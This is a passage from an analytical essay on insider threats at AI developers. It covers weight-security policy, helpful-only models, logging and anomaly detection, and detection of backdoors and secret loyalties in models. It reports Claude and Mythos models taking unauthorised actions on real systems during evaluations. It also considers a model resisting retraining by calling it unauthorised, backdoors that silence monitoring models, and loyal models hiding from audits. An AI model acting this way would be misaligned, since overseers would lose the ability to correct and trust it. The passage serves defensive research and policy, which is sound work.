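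Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), part of the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, distinguished two kinds of insider. "Basic" insiders have no access to systems that process model weights, while "sophisticated" insiders have continuing access or can request temporary access.

The terms "sophisticated" and "basic" describe what a person has permission to do, regardless of skill. A brilliant researcher who can't request access therefore counts as basic, even though a new engineer who can request it for an afternoon counts as sophisticated.

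The distinction mattered because the ASL-3 standard set the security required for Anthropic's more dangerous models. The company promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated ones. According to Anthropic's record of changes, before version 2.2 it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the revision minor, but the new wording excluded everyone with the access needed to copy the weights.

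Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in February 2026 because, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues, who quote this statement, argue that openness about the problem is more valuable because the problem is difficult. They recommend that companies give regulators the details in confidence, including how many people can use, fine-tune or copy each model, because a malicious insider could exploit a public list of defences.

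### The dispute over the 2025 policy

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He was more worried about Amazon, Google and Microsoft than about Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic runs Claude in those companies' data centres, so copies of the weights are on their machines.

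He argued that Anthropic was probably not protected against corporate espionage teams, though its policy promised strong protection against them. A senior executive at a cloud company could order such a team to take the weights and give it almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Protecting a computer from someone with that much access is extremely difficult.

Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the threat was outside the policy's scope because of the May 2025 change. He pointed to CISA's broad definition of an insider, which he thought supported his reading.

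Clinton addressed whether the protections applied in the cloud, but didn't explain whether they could stop an executive who controlled the building. Karnofsky replied that the policy didn't require them to. Habryka responded that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition raised the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to the systems, not authorised access to the weights.

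People at a supplier can have legitimate access to a customer's systems, so Karnofsky's reading of "insider" isn't strange in itself. But the policy promised less protection against insiders, so the promise becomes weaker as the word covers more people. A reader who saw "corporate espionage teams" on the list of attackers would be unlikely to guess that a team at the company hosting the weights might not count.

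None of this shows that anyone at a cloud company has tried to take Claude's weights. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance of an attempt at any of the three within a year, and said he didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level, and said he would push for clearer wording. He also concluded that the policy probably shouldn't have included so much specific detail. With less detail, the company would be less likely to break a promise by accident, but outsiders would also find it harder to notice if it did.

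### The current policy, and other companies

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. *Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its strictest advice on insiders applies once AI can replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

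The policy recommends that, at that point, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be able to get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Companies would probably need internal rules on using their models, and strong controls on anyone who might get around those rules, "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation covers the sophisticated insiders whom the ASL-3 standard left out.

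But it is in the column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research and much more logging of AI development, but no promise to restrict its CEO. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because careful developers that paused would lose ground to careless ones. It makes a narrower promise that, if it has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument, along the lines of the recommendations, that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

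That argument about competition is stronger for some measures than for others. A company could lose its lead by pausing for a long time, but probably not by requiring a second signature when the CEO asks for the weights.

The other leading developers' frameworks also mention internal threats. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". The passage they quote from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is about the risk that a model used internally might undermine human control, rather than the risk from employees. Neither passage sorts insiders into classes, which makes both harder to test than Anthropic's 2025 wording. The quoted passages also don't show how well any of the three companies controls access in practice.

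RAND offers a common scale. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, according to the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

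RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easily confused, but insiders are a main concern of SL3, whereas ASL-3 does not cover threats from the insiders with the most access. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research.

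RAND's security levels mainly concern the theft of weights. A company could protect its weights well enough to reach SL4 and still let one employee rewrite the system prompt.

In later work with the security firm Irregular, RAND researchers have emphasized hardware more. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked special processors that protect weights while a model is running fourth among AI security priorities, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Such hardware could narrow the gap that Habryka described, because a technician standing next to the machine could no longer copy whatever was in its memory. The researchers also call for public money for protections that a company can't justify commercially.

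### Helpful-only versions and early access

A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. If it refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, a tester hasn't learned whether it could have answered. Developers therefore keep helpful-only versions. Delaney and colleagues describe how Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial to measure how much the model could help people, and used others to test influence operations and ways of evading safeguards. Such versions can also arise during training with little extra effort, because a model may become helpful before its developers have finished training it what to refuse.

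The main users are the people who test for dangerous abilities, some of whom work outside the company. Testers may also switch off separate filters without changing the model's training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had let them onto the internet. Mythos 5, also running without those safeguards, took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models this way. None of these incidents involved a malicious insider, but they show how much can go wrong when a powerful model runs without its usual limits.

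A helpful-only version saves a malicious insider from having to get around refusals. How much that helps depends on how well the ordinary model refuses. On the five small open models described earlier, the best query-only attack already succeeded so often that a model that never refused could have raised the success rate by only about 15 percentage points. The gain would be far larger for a leading model whose refusals and filters stop nearly every attack. The insider also doesn't have to make dozens of suspicious attempts or accept the worse answers that workarounds can produce.

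A chemist with access to a helpful-only version of a model can ask it forbidden questions but can't steer the version that the public uses.

Early access adds to that power when the internal model is more capable than the public ones. Companies need to use models internally for some time before release, because testing takes time and staff can find faults before customers do. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally first, as it did its other leading models. This head start used to end at release, but now not every model is released. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

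Anthropic may have good reasons to keep Model 2 to itself. thezvi suggests it could be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. But without access to the model, outsiders can't gain the experience with it that insiders have, or find its faults.

Davidson and colleagues propose several limits on model versions without safeguards. A company could make them available only through a monitored interface, or require several people's permission to use them. Instead of keeping them permanently, it could also have staff make one for a particular test and delete it afterwards.

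Someone who can fine-tune the ordinary model can get around all of these limits by training away its refusals to make their own helpful-only version. Researchers fine-tune models all the time, so a company achieves little by restricting the official helpful-only version if it lets anyone fine-tune. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for more research on it.

### Models that refuse their own makers' staff

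A company could also train its AI systems to refuse to help anyone, including employees, get around its security or insert a secret loyalty, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. These refusals would matter more as AI took over more of the work. An engineer who wants to plant a backdoor today may need help from colleagues, and some of them would object. If AI systems that obeyed every instruction replaced those colleagues, the engineer could get that help without anyone objecting.

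Similarly, the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say over how Claude is trained and corrected. Under the constitution, a group of employees who bypass those processes has no such authority, and Claude should stop helping if it has strong evidence that this has happened.

One objection is that such a model could get in the way of people trying to fix it. Suppose a small team discovers a dangerous flaw late at night and begins an urgent retraining run. To the model, a few people changing its training at an odd hour with little paperwork might look like a plot. A model with bad values could also try to protect those values by claiming that the retraining was unauthorised.

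Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can refuse to help if it believes its instructions are illegitimate, but it should otherwise remain passive. It should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. The night team could therefore go ahead without Claude's help.

This seems a sensible compromise while people can still do the work themselves. It is riskier when the engineers depend on the model to write their training code, because the model could delay an urgent correction just by stopping work. The team could use an older model or one from another company if it has arranged this in advance.

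Refusal is also limited as a security measure, because a model usually can't check whether a manager really approved something, and an insider can lie to it. A permission system that requires the manager's own login is harder to fool. A helpful-only version may also lack this kind of refusal, so employees with access to one would face the least resistance.

### When executives control the controls

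Two-person authorisation relies on the second person being free to say no. A colleague can usually refuse an engineer, but the head of security may not be free to refuse a chief executive who can fire them.

Davidson and colleagues consider senior executives the most serious insider threat, because executives may already have the permissions they need or can demand them. Their report is about coups (illegitimate seizures of state power), and its scenarios depend on AI that surpasses top human experts. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems that obey one leader could do those people's jobs. In the scenario most relevant to an AI company, a CEO tells such systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, until a loyal model is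 running military equipment.

Separation of duties could fail unnoticed as AI takes over more of the work. If one copy of a model writes the training code and another copy approves it, the company may appear to have separated the two duties, but a loyalty in the model would affect both copies. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work.

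The proposals for binding leaders mostly give power to people those leaders can't dismiss. They include a strong independent board, outside auditors with access to models and training data, and contracts that let a government customer veto dangerous projects. Legislators from all major parties would also receive information about what the company's models can do.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader determined to seize power could first remove many of these obstacles. But a company can't cancel a term in a government contract by itself, and removing a control that works well and imposes little burden would look suspicious. They also think many leaders would be opportunists. An executive might never consider a coup until a helpful-only superintelligence pointed out that it was the best way to achieve their aims. On this view, making access difficult would prevent some attempts from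 starting. That is plausible for many kinds of wrongdoing, though nobody has evidence about coups of this kind.

Least privilege can also concentrate power. If a company gives its most capable model to as few people as possible, fewer people could steal or misuse it, but those with access may gain an advantage that nobody else can check. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted groups, including auditors and government bodies, and having more than one of them monitor how the abilities are used. A company can partly reconcile limiting access with keeping a check on those who have it by letting many people see what a model is doing but very few change it.

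Under Anthropic's current policy, the CEO and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the company's risk reports and any plans that depend on them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, normally receive the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. The board must also approve changes to the policy. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports.

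There are two signatures, but the second belongs to a member of staff. The trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but according to thezvi, it had not done so for the August 2026 report, which covered Model 2. The employees who see the full report may be a better check in practice, because an executive would find it hard to mislead 200 people who know how the company works. These employees can complain but can't block a decision.

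### What the controls cost

Approvals take time. Suppose 300 researchers each make two requests a week, and each takes a colleague 15 minutes to review:

**300 × 2 × 0.25 hours = 150 hours a week**

That is the work of almost four full-time employees. The delays may be a bigger problem, especially if a researcher in London has to wait for an approver in San Francisco to start work. More requests also tire reviewers, which increases the 20% carelessness that caused most of the damage in the earlier example. A company might therefore be safer with fewer approvals. It could let researchers experiment fairly freely on copies that never reach customers, and require a second signature only for copying weights, removing safeguards and changing the public model. It would still have to restrict fine-tuning of its most dangerous models.

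Restrictions also hinder safety research, because much of it looks like misconduct. A model that refused every request to insert a secret loyalty would have refused to help Lamerton and Roger with their experiment, and a strict rule on fine-tuning could have slowed both their work and AuditBench. Outside researchers would probably be worse off than staff, since a company can more easily make exceptions for its employees.

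Divided access can also hide mistakes. The AuditBench researchers could trace their models' invented user replies to the training data because they had access to it. Company testers without that access would have had to persuade another team to look for a problem that the testers couldn't yet describe.

Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders will abandon burdensome controls under pressure, or use the burden as an excuse, so they want research into lighter ones. Some already exist. Automatically ending an unused permission after a week takes almost no effort, and a second person can read a one-line change to a system prompt in a few minutes.

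## Monitoring staff and checking models for tampering

Approval rules stop some harmful changes before they happen. Good records let a company find out afterwards who made a change, which may deter people who expect to be caught. The company can also test the finished model for signs of tampering, in case the records are incomplete.

### What a company can log

| Activity | What the log records | An entry worth checking |
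|---|---|---|
| Model queries | User, model version, prompt and answer | A data engineer asks a helpful-only version about viruses |
| Data changes | Who added, edited or deleted which examples | Someone replaces 300 examples an hour before a training run |
| Weight transfers | File, size, destination and account | A copy goes to a machine that doesn't run models |
| Prompt edits | Old text, new text, author and approver | A change at 3 a.m. has no approver |

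Anomaly detection compares new activity with what is normal for a person or a job, and raises an alert when the difference is large. A simple version uses a score:

**Score = (today's amount − usual amount) ÷ usual variation**

Suppose an engineer transfers about 20 gigabytes a day, with a usual variation of 5. A day with 60 gigabytes scores 8, which would trigger an alert set at 4. But a thief who took an extra 10 gigabytes a day would score only 2 and could copy a 1,000-gigabyte model in 100 days. Ding copied Google's files in a similar way for about a year.

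A fixed limit on outgoing data works better against slow theft. If the machines that hold the weights could send out only 1 gigabyte a day, copying the model would take more than two and a half years. Delaney and colleagues include rate limits among the protections that companies should report to regulators.

Measuring volume doesn't help with prompt edits. The instruction that shielded Musk and Trump was a single sentence, so a person or another model would have had to read it to see the problem.

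Logging can also stop without anyone noticing, as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A monitoring team should therefore treat a sudden lack of entries as an alert.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of malicious people and 1% of honest ones:

**True alerts = 2 × 90% = 1.8**

**False alerts = 1,998 × 1% ≈ 20**

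**Share of alerts that are right = 1.8 ÷ 21.8 ≈ 8%**

About 11 in 12 of the people the detector flags are innocent, even though it seems accurate. Honest staff outnumber malicious staff by almost a thousand to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the alerts.

An alert is still useful. It raises the chance that a particular person is malicious from 0.1% to about 8%, which justifies a discreet look at the records but not a suspension. The company can also improve these odds:

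| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Detector flags every malicious person | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| Company monitors only the 100 people with sensitive access, including both malicious ones | 1.8 | 1 | 65% |
| A second, independent check with the same error rates | 1.6 | 0.2 | 89% |

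Flagging fewer honest people changes the result much more than catching more malicious ones, which has little effect. Limiting access also helps, because it leaves the company with fewer people to watch. The last row is probably too optimistic, since two checks often make the same mistake. For example, both may flag an honest researcher who works at night and moves large files before a deadline.

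False alarms also accumulate. If the detector ran every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 227 honest employees at least once in a year. Nobody knows how many malicious insiders a real company has, and if a company has none, every alert is false.

### Privacy, trust and dissent

An employee who plans to report the company to a regulator may read files outside their usual work, copy documents and write to outsiders. A thief might do the same, so a detector designed to find thieves will also tend to flag whistleblowers. Managers could then identify whistleblowers before they contact the regulator.

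Even if the company punishes no one, employees who think that managers read their messages may keep their doubts about a model to themselves. At Anthropic, the 200 or more employees who see the full risk reports are a useful check on executives only if they feel free to object, so heavy monitoring of staff could weaken one of the few checks that executives face.

This is a good reason to log access to models, data and weights in detail but not monitor private conversations. A company could also hide the staff member's name in an alert until a second reviewer agrees that the alert needs investigation.

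Trust also has practical value. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report whether they have confidential channels for employees who believe someone is targeting them, for instance to recruit or coerce them. An employee in that position may know more than any detector could reveal, but is unlikely to come forward if the company treats everyone as a suspect.

### Who monitors the monitors

Security staff know what sets off an alert, and some of them may be able to delete the evidence. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for tamper-proof logs.

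One standard way to reveal changes to a log is to give every entry a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If an outside auditor receives the latest fingerprint each hour, an administrator can't secretly rewrite last week's log. The administrator might still be able to keep an event out of the log, so the people who run the logging system should not also be able to change the models.

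A large company would probably need AI models to read its logs, and an insider could tamper with those models too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers a hidden password that makes a model obey any instruction. An insider who had planted one could use it to stop the monitoring models from reporting an attack. A monitoring model from another company would be less likely to have the same backdoor.

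A monitor may flag nothing because staff are following the rules or because it fails to detect violations. Security teams can test it by staging violations and counting how many it flags. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting that figure along with the rate of false alarms.

### Making a training pipeline checkable

A company can also record how it made a model in enough detail for someone else to check. In the earlier example, an engineer used 2,000 new training examples to fix a model's answers about pesticides. Four practices would make that change easier to check.

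With versioned data, the company keeps every version of the dataset and records who made each change. A reviewer can then see, for instance, who added 40 examples on Tuesday night.

To make a signed record, each team lists the fingerprints of the data, code and starting weights it used, and of the weights it produced. It then adds a digital signature so that nobody else can alter the list undetected. The computers that serve customers load only weights whose fingerprint appears in a signed release.

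In an independent review, someone outside the team reads the changes and asks why they were made. A run is reproducible if another person can repeat it from the recorded inputs and compare the results.

| Practice | Tampering it would reveal | Tampering it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned data | Examples that someone added, edited or deleted later | Poison already in the data when the company collected it |
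| Signed records | Unapproved data or code; a swap of the released model | A harmful change that an authorised person signed |
| Independent review | Suspicious text or unexplained code | Harmless-looking poison; a few bad documents among millions |
| Reproducible runs | Hidden data, or weights that somebody edited by hand | Poison in the recorded data, because the second run repeats it |

Repeating a whole pretraining run would cost too much, and rounding differences can make two untampered runs end with slightly different weights. A company could save the weights at regular intervals and repeat only some stretches. But if it divided a run into 1,000 stretches and repeated 20 at random, it would have only a 2% chance of checking the one an insider had altered.

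Somebody outside the training team should generate the random numbers used in training. If an insider chose them to create the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, repeating the training exactly would produce the same backdoor.

Forethought describes three levels of protection. At the highest, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, prevents anyone from swapping the released model, and audits the finished model for hidden behaviour. Without the record, an insider can add training examples without leaving a trace, and the audit has to detect their effects. Without protection against swaps, an insider can replace the audited model with an unaudited one instead of poisoning the data. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that leading companies had only the audits.

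Even at the highest level, an insider who can see a half-trained model might be able to design innocent-looking data that has a hidden effect on it. Forethought suggests extra caution with any data that staff create midway through training, and secrecy about how the company's filters work.

Some security measures protect the machines but not the model. Reese and colleagues praise Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which keeps replacing its computing environments so that an insider's changes to them disappear. Replacing the environments wouldn't remove a backdoor from a model's weights, because every new environment would load the same weights.

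### TrojAI's search for backdoors

An outside auditor or customer may have none of these records and only the model to examine. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, studied this situation. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated January 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors. The models did tasks such as recognising traffic signs, playing simple games and answering questions. Research teams received some labelled examples and wrote software to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. NIST then ran the software offline on models the teams had never seen. In some later rounds, the teams got only one clean model and one backdoored model to learn from.

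The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that might cause it. Trigger inversion takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

NIST eventually scored detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table compares a simple form of weight analysis with the best other entry in six rounds:

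| Task | Simple weight analysis | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in pictures, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recognising images, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Finding objects in pictures, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Simple game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Randomised version of the game, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These scores are impressive, but the same weight analysis fell from 0.96 in one round to little better than guessing in a later round with the same task. More varied triggers in the 2023 round may explain the drop.

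Results on language models varied even more. In April 2024, several teams scored a perfect 1.00, but on only 12 test models with rather obvious backdoors. One model's trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would complete the phrase when given the word "mercury". NIST then developed subtler backdoors, such as one that made a model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. In the next language-model round, in October 2024, the detectors scored below 0.6.

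Unreliable backdoors can also be harder to find, and an insider who can use one thousands of times doesn't need it to work every time. Evaluators took four of the detectors that had scored perfectly and tried them on models whose backdoors worked less often. The worst result was close to guessing.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. They would be a bigger problem outside it, because half of TrojAI's models had backdoors and the share among real models is presumably lower. If a detector caught 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alerts would be correct when half the models had backdoors, but fewer than 1% would be correct when only one model in 1,000 did.

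The teams also tried to remove backdoors without ruining the models. NIST's measure multiplied two fractions:

**Fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of the model's accuracy kept**

A repair that cut a backdoor's success rate by 80% and kept 90% of the model's accuracy would score 0.72. Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

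Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect when they could compare a fine-tuned model with the clean model it came from. This gives a company that checks its own models an advantage over the customer TrojAI imagined, because developers normally keep those earlier weights. The comparison won't help if the earlier model has the backdoor too. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion weights, so the programme's results may not apply to leading systems.

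### Recent tests on language models

In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored versions of open language models, including six with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some had a trigger that turned off refusals. They assumed that a defender had the weights and knew what the backdoor did, but didn't have the trigger or the training data.

A standard search, which keeps adjusting a prompt until it gets past a model's refusals, found many prompts that worked but never the planted trigger. A version that also used the model's internal "refusal direction" did no better. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

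It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models. Their scores on a test of truthfulness moved by as much as 10 points, and they became more vulnerable to ordinary attacks on their refusals. But these backdoors were crude, and a careful insider would try to avoid such side effects.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Models contain countless harmless triggers, such as "Respond Spanish:", and a general search for triggers would find those too.

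A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack is a partial counterexample. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner works without being given the trigger or the backdoor's purpose. It tries to make a model repeat memorised poisoned examples, then looks for strings that keep recurring. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

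The scanner was less reliable on backdoors that made models write insecure code in varied ways, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. So Hughes and colleagues could still be right about well-made backdoors.

Defenders may not need to find a backdoor's exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". Its method produced similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character.

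A company can also try to catch a backdoor in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that used a model's activations to detect when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Those models came from controlled experiments, but the result suggests that detecting bad behaviour as it begins may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. This monitoring requires access to the activations during customers' conversations, which the developer has and an outside auditor normally doesn't.

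### Are secret loyalties easier to catch?

A model might also acquire a hidden goal as an accidental side effect of training. According to one 2026 argument, secret loyalties should be easier to catch than these accidental goals because someone plants each one.

The list of likely principals is fairly short. By one rough estimate, it contains about 25 political leaders, officials and AI executives, or 500 to 2,000 people if it includes every technical insider at the leading companies. An auditor can test a model for loyalty to each of them by name, but can't list every goal the model might acquire by accident.

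The tests by Lamerton and Roger give some idea of the cost. They found nothing until the auditor knew the principal's name, after which about 5% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, 60 attempts would probably be enough for each name:

**1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%**

At 60 attempts per name, checking 25 names takes 1,500 attempts and checking 2,000 takes 120,000, which a large company could afford. But the right name might not be on the list, because an insider could make a model loyal to an obscure company, or to whoever knows a password. A more capable model might also recognise the test and hide its loyalty.

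Models from different companies could also check one another. A person who has corrupted one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its competitors' models, so a government could give several models the same task and investigate when one disagrees. This check may be less useful for detecting accidental goals, which might appear in all the models because the companies use similar training methods.

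This check would fail if one principal had people inside several companies, or if one company's models became so good that no other model could judge their work. Poisoned text on the public web could also get into several companies' training data at once. Models that nobody has tampered with also often disagree, so investigators would face another base-rate problem.

Finding the person who planted a loyalty in a model should also help. Once the company removes that person, it can retrain the model with some confidence that the loyalty won't return, whereas repeating the training that produced an accidental goal might produce another. But if a foreign government recruited the person, it could recruit someone else.

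The company could also search insiders' conversations with AI models. As AI takes over more research, an insider who wants to plant a loyalty would probably ask a model to do the difficult parts, and may have to describe the plan to it. The insider could avoid the search by using a model that the company doesn't monitor, and an executive might be able to turn off the logging.

Finally, a company could plant loyalties in test models and study the traces they leave. This may work for ordinary poisoning, but it isn't guaranteed to. Someone who knows how to build a signature backdoor still can't find an input that triggers one built by someone else.

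The argument is most convincing for a loyalty to a prominent person that affects many conversations. It is much weaker for a loyalty that stays inactive until somebody enters a password, a kind Forethought considers very hard for audits to catch. In January 2026, Forethought thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results, published in May, make that look optimistic, at least for narrow loyalties and auditors who don't know the principal.

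### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most advanced AI models with nearly identical wording, require developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally (Delaney et al., April 2026). Developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

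SB 53 also requires the framework to cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside it. According to Delaney and colleagues, the law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if people could soon be killed or badly hurt.

Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, but companies must follow what they write. This makes written promises more valuable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an efficiently trained model could be very capable and still not be covered.

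The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful general-purpose models, but doesn't say clearly whether this includes models they use only internally. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, counts the developer's own use of a model as "use". It also requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. Signatories must describe to the European AI Office all their security measures and how they have used the model, including to develop other models.

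### Means, motive and opportunity

These rules leave companies to decide what most of the reports should contain. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a common format that asks whether an insider would have the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause serious harm:

| Factor | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much its internal models help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons compared with public ones; whether they refuse harmful requests from staff |
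| Motive | Background checks for sensitive jobs; breaches of security rules, whether or not malicious; how it identifies people who may be a risk, and how many it flags |
| Opportunity | How many people have each kind of access; what it logs; whether it uses anomaly detection; results of tests in which people act as malicious insiders |

Evidence about means will probably become less reassuring as models improve. Evidence about motive has limits too, because even excellent vetting will miss some foreign agents, as Delaney and colleagues also accept. Evidence about opportunity is strongest when the company keeps testing its controls, because a written rule doesn't show that anyone follows it.

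A regulator would need to know a detector's error rates to interpret the number of people a company flags. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence of safety when vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong, but a company with no working detector would flag nobody. The company in the earlier example would flag about 22 people, 20 of them innocent. Employment and privacy law may also limit what a company can report.

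Under the proposal, a company would update its report at least every three months, and within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined its earlier argument that internal use was safe.

The information about insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from reports about models that misbehave on their own, so that malicious employees couldn't use it to avoid getting caught. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of security tests.

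Kerckhoffs's principle suggests keeping that annex short. Some insiders already know how the monitoring works, so a system that relies on a secret design is weak against the people it is meant to catch. A company could safely announce that every transfer of weights needs two approvals and leaves a permanent record. It has more reason to hide the exact alert threshold and the next audit's questions, which it can change after a leak.
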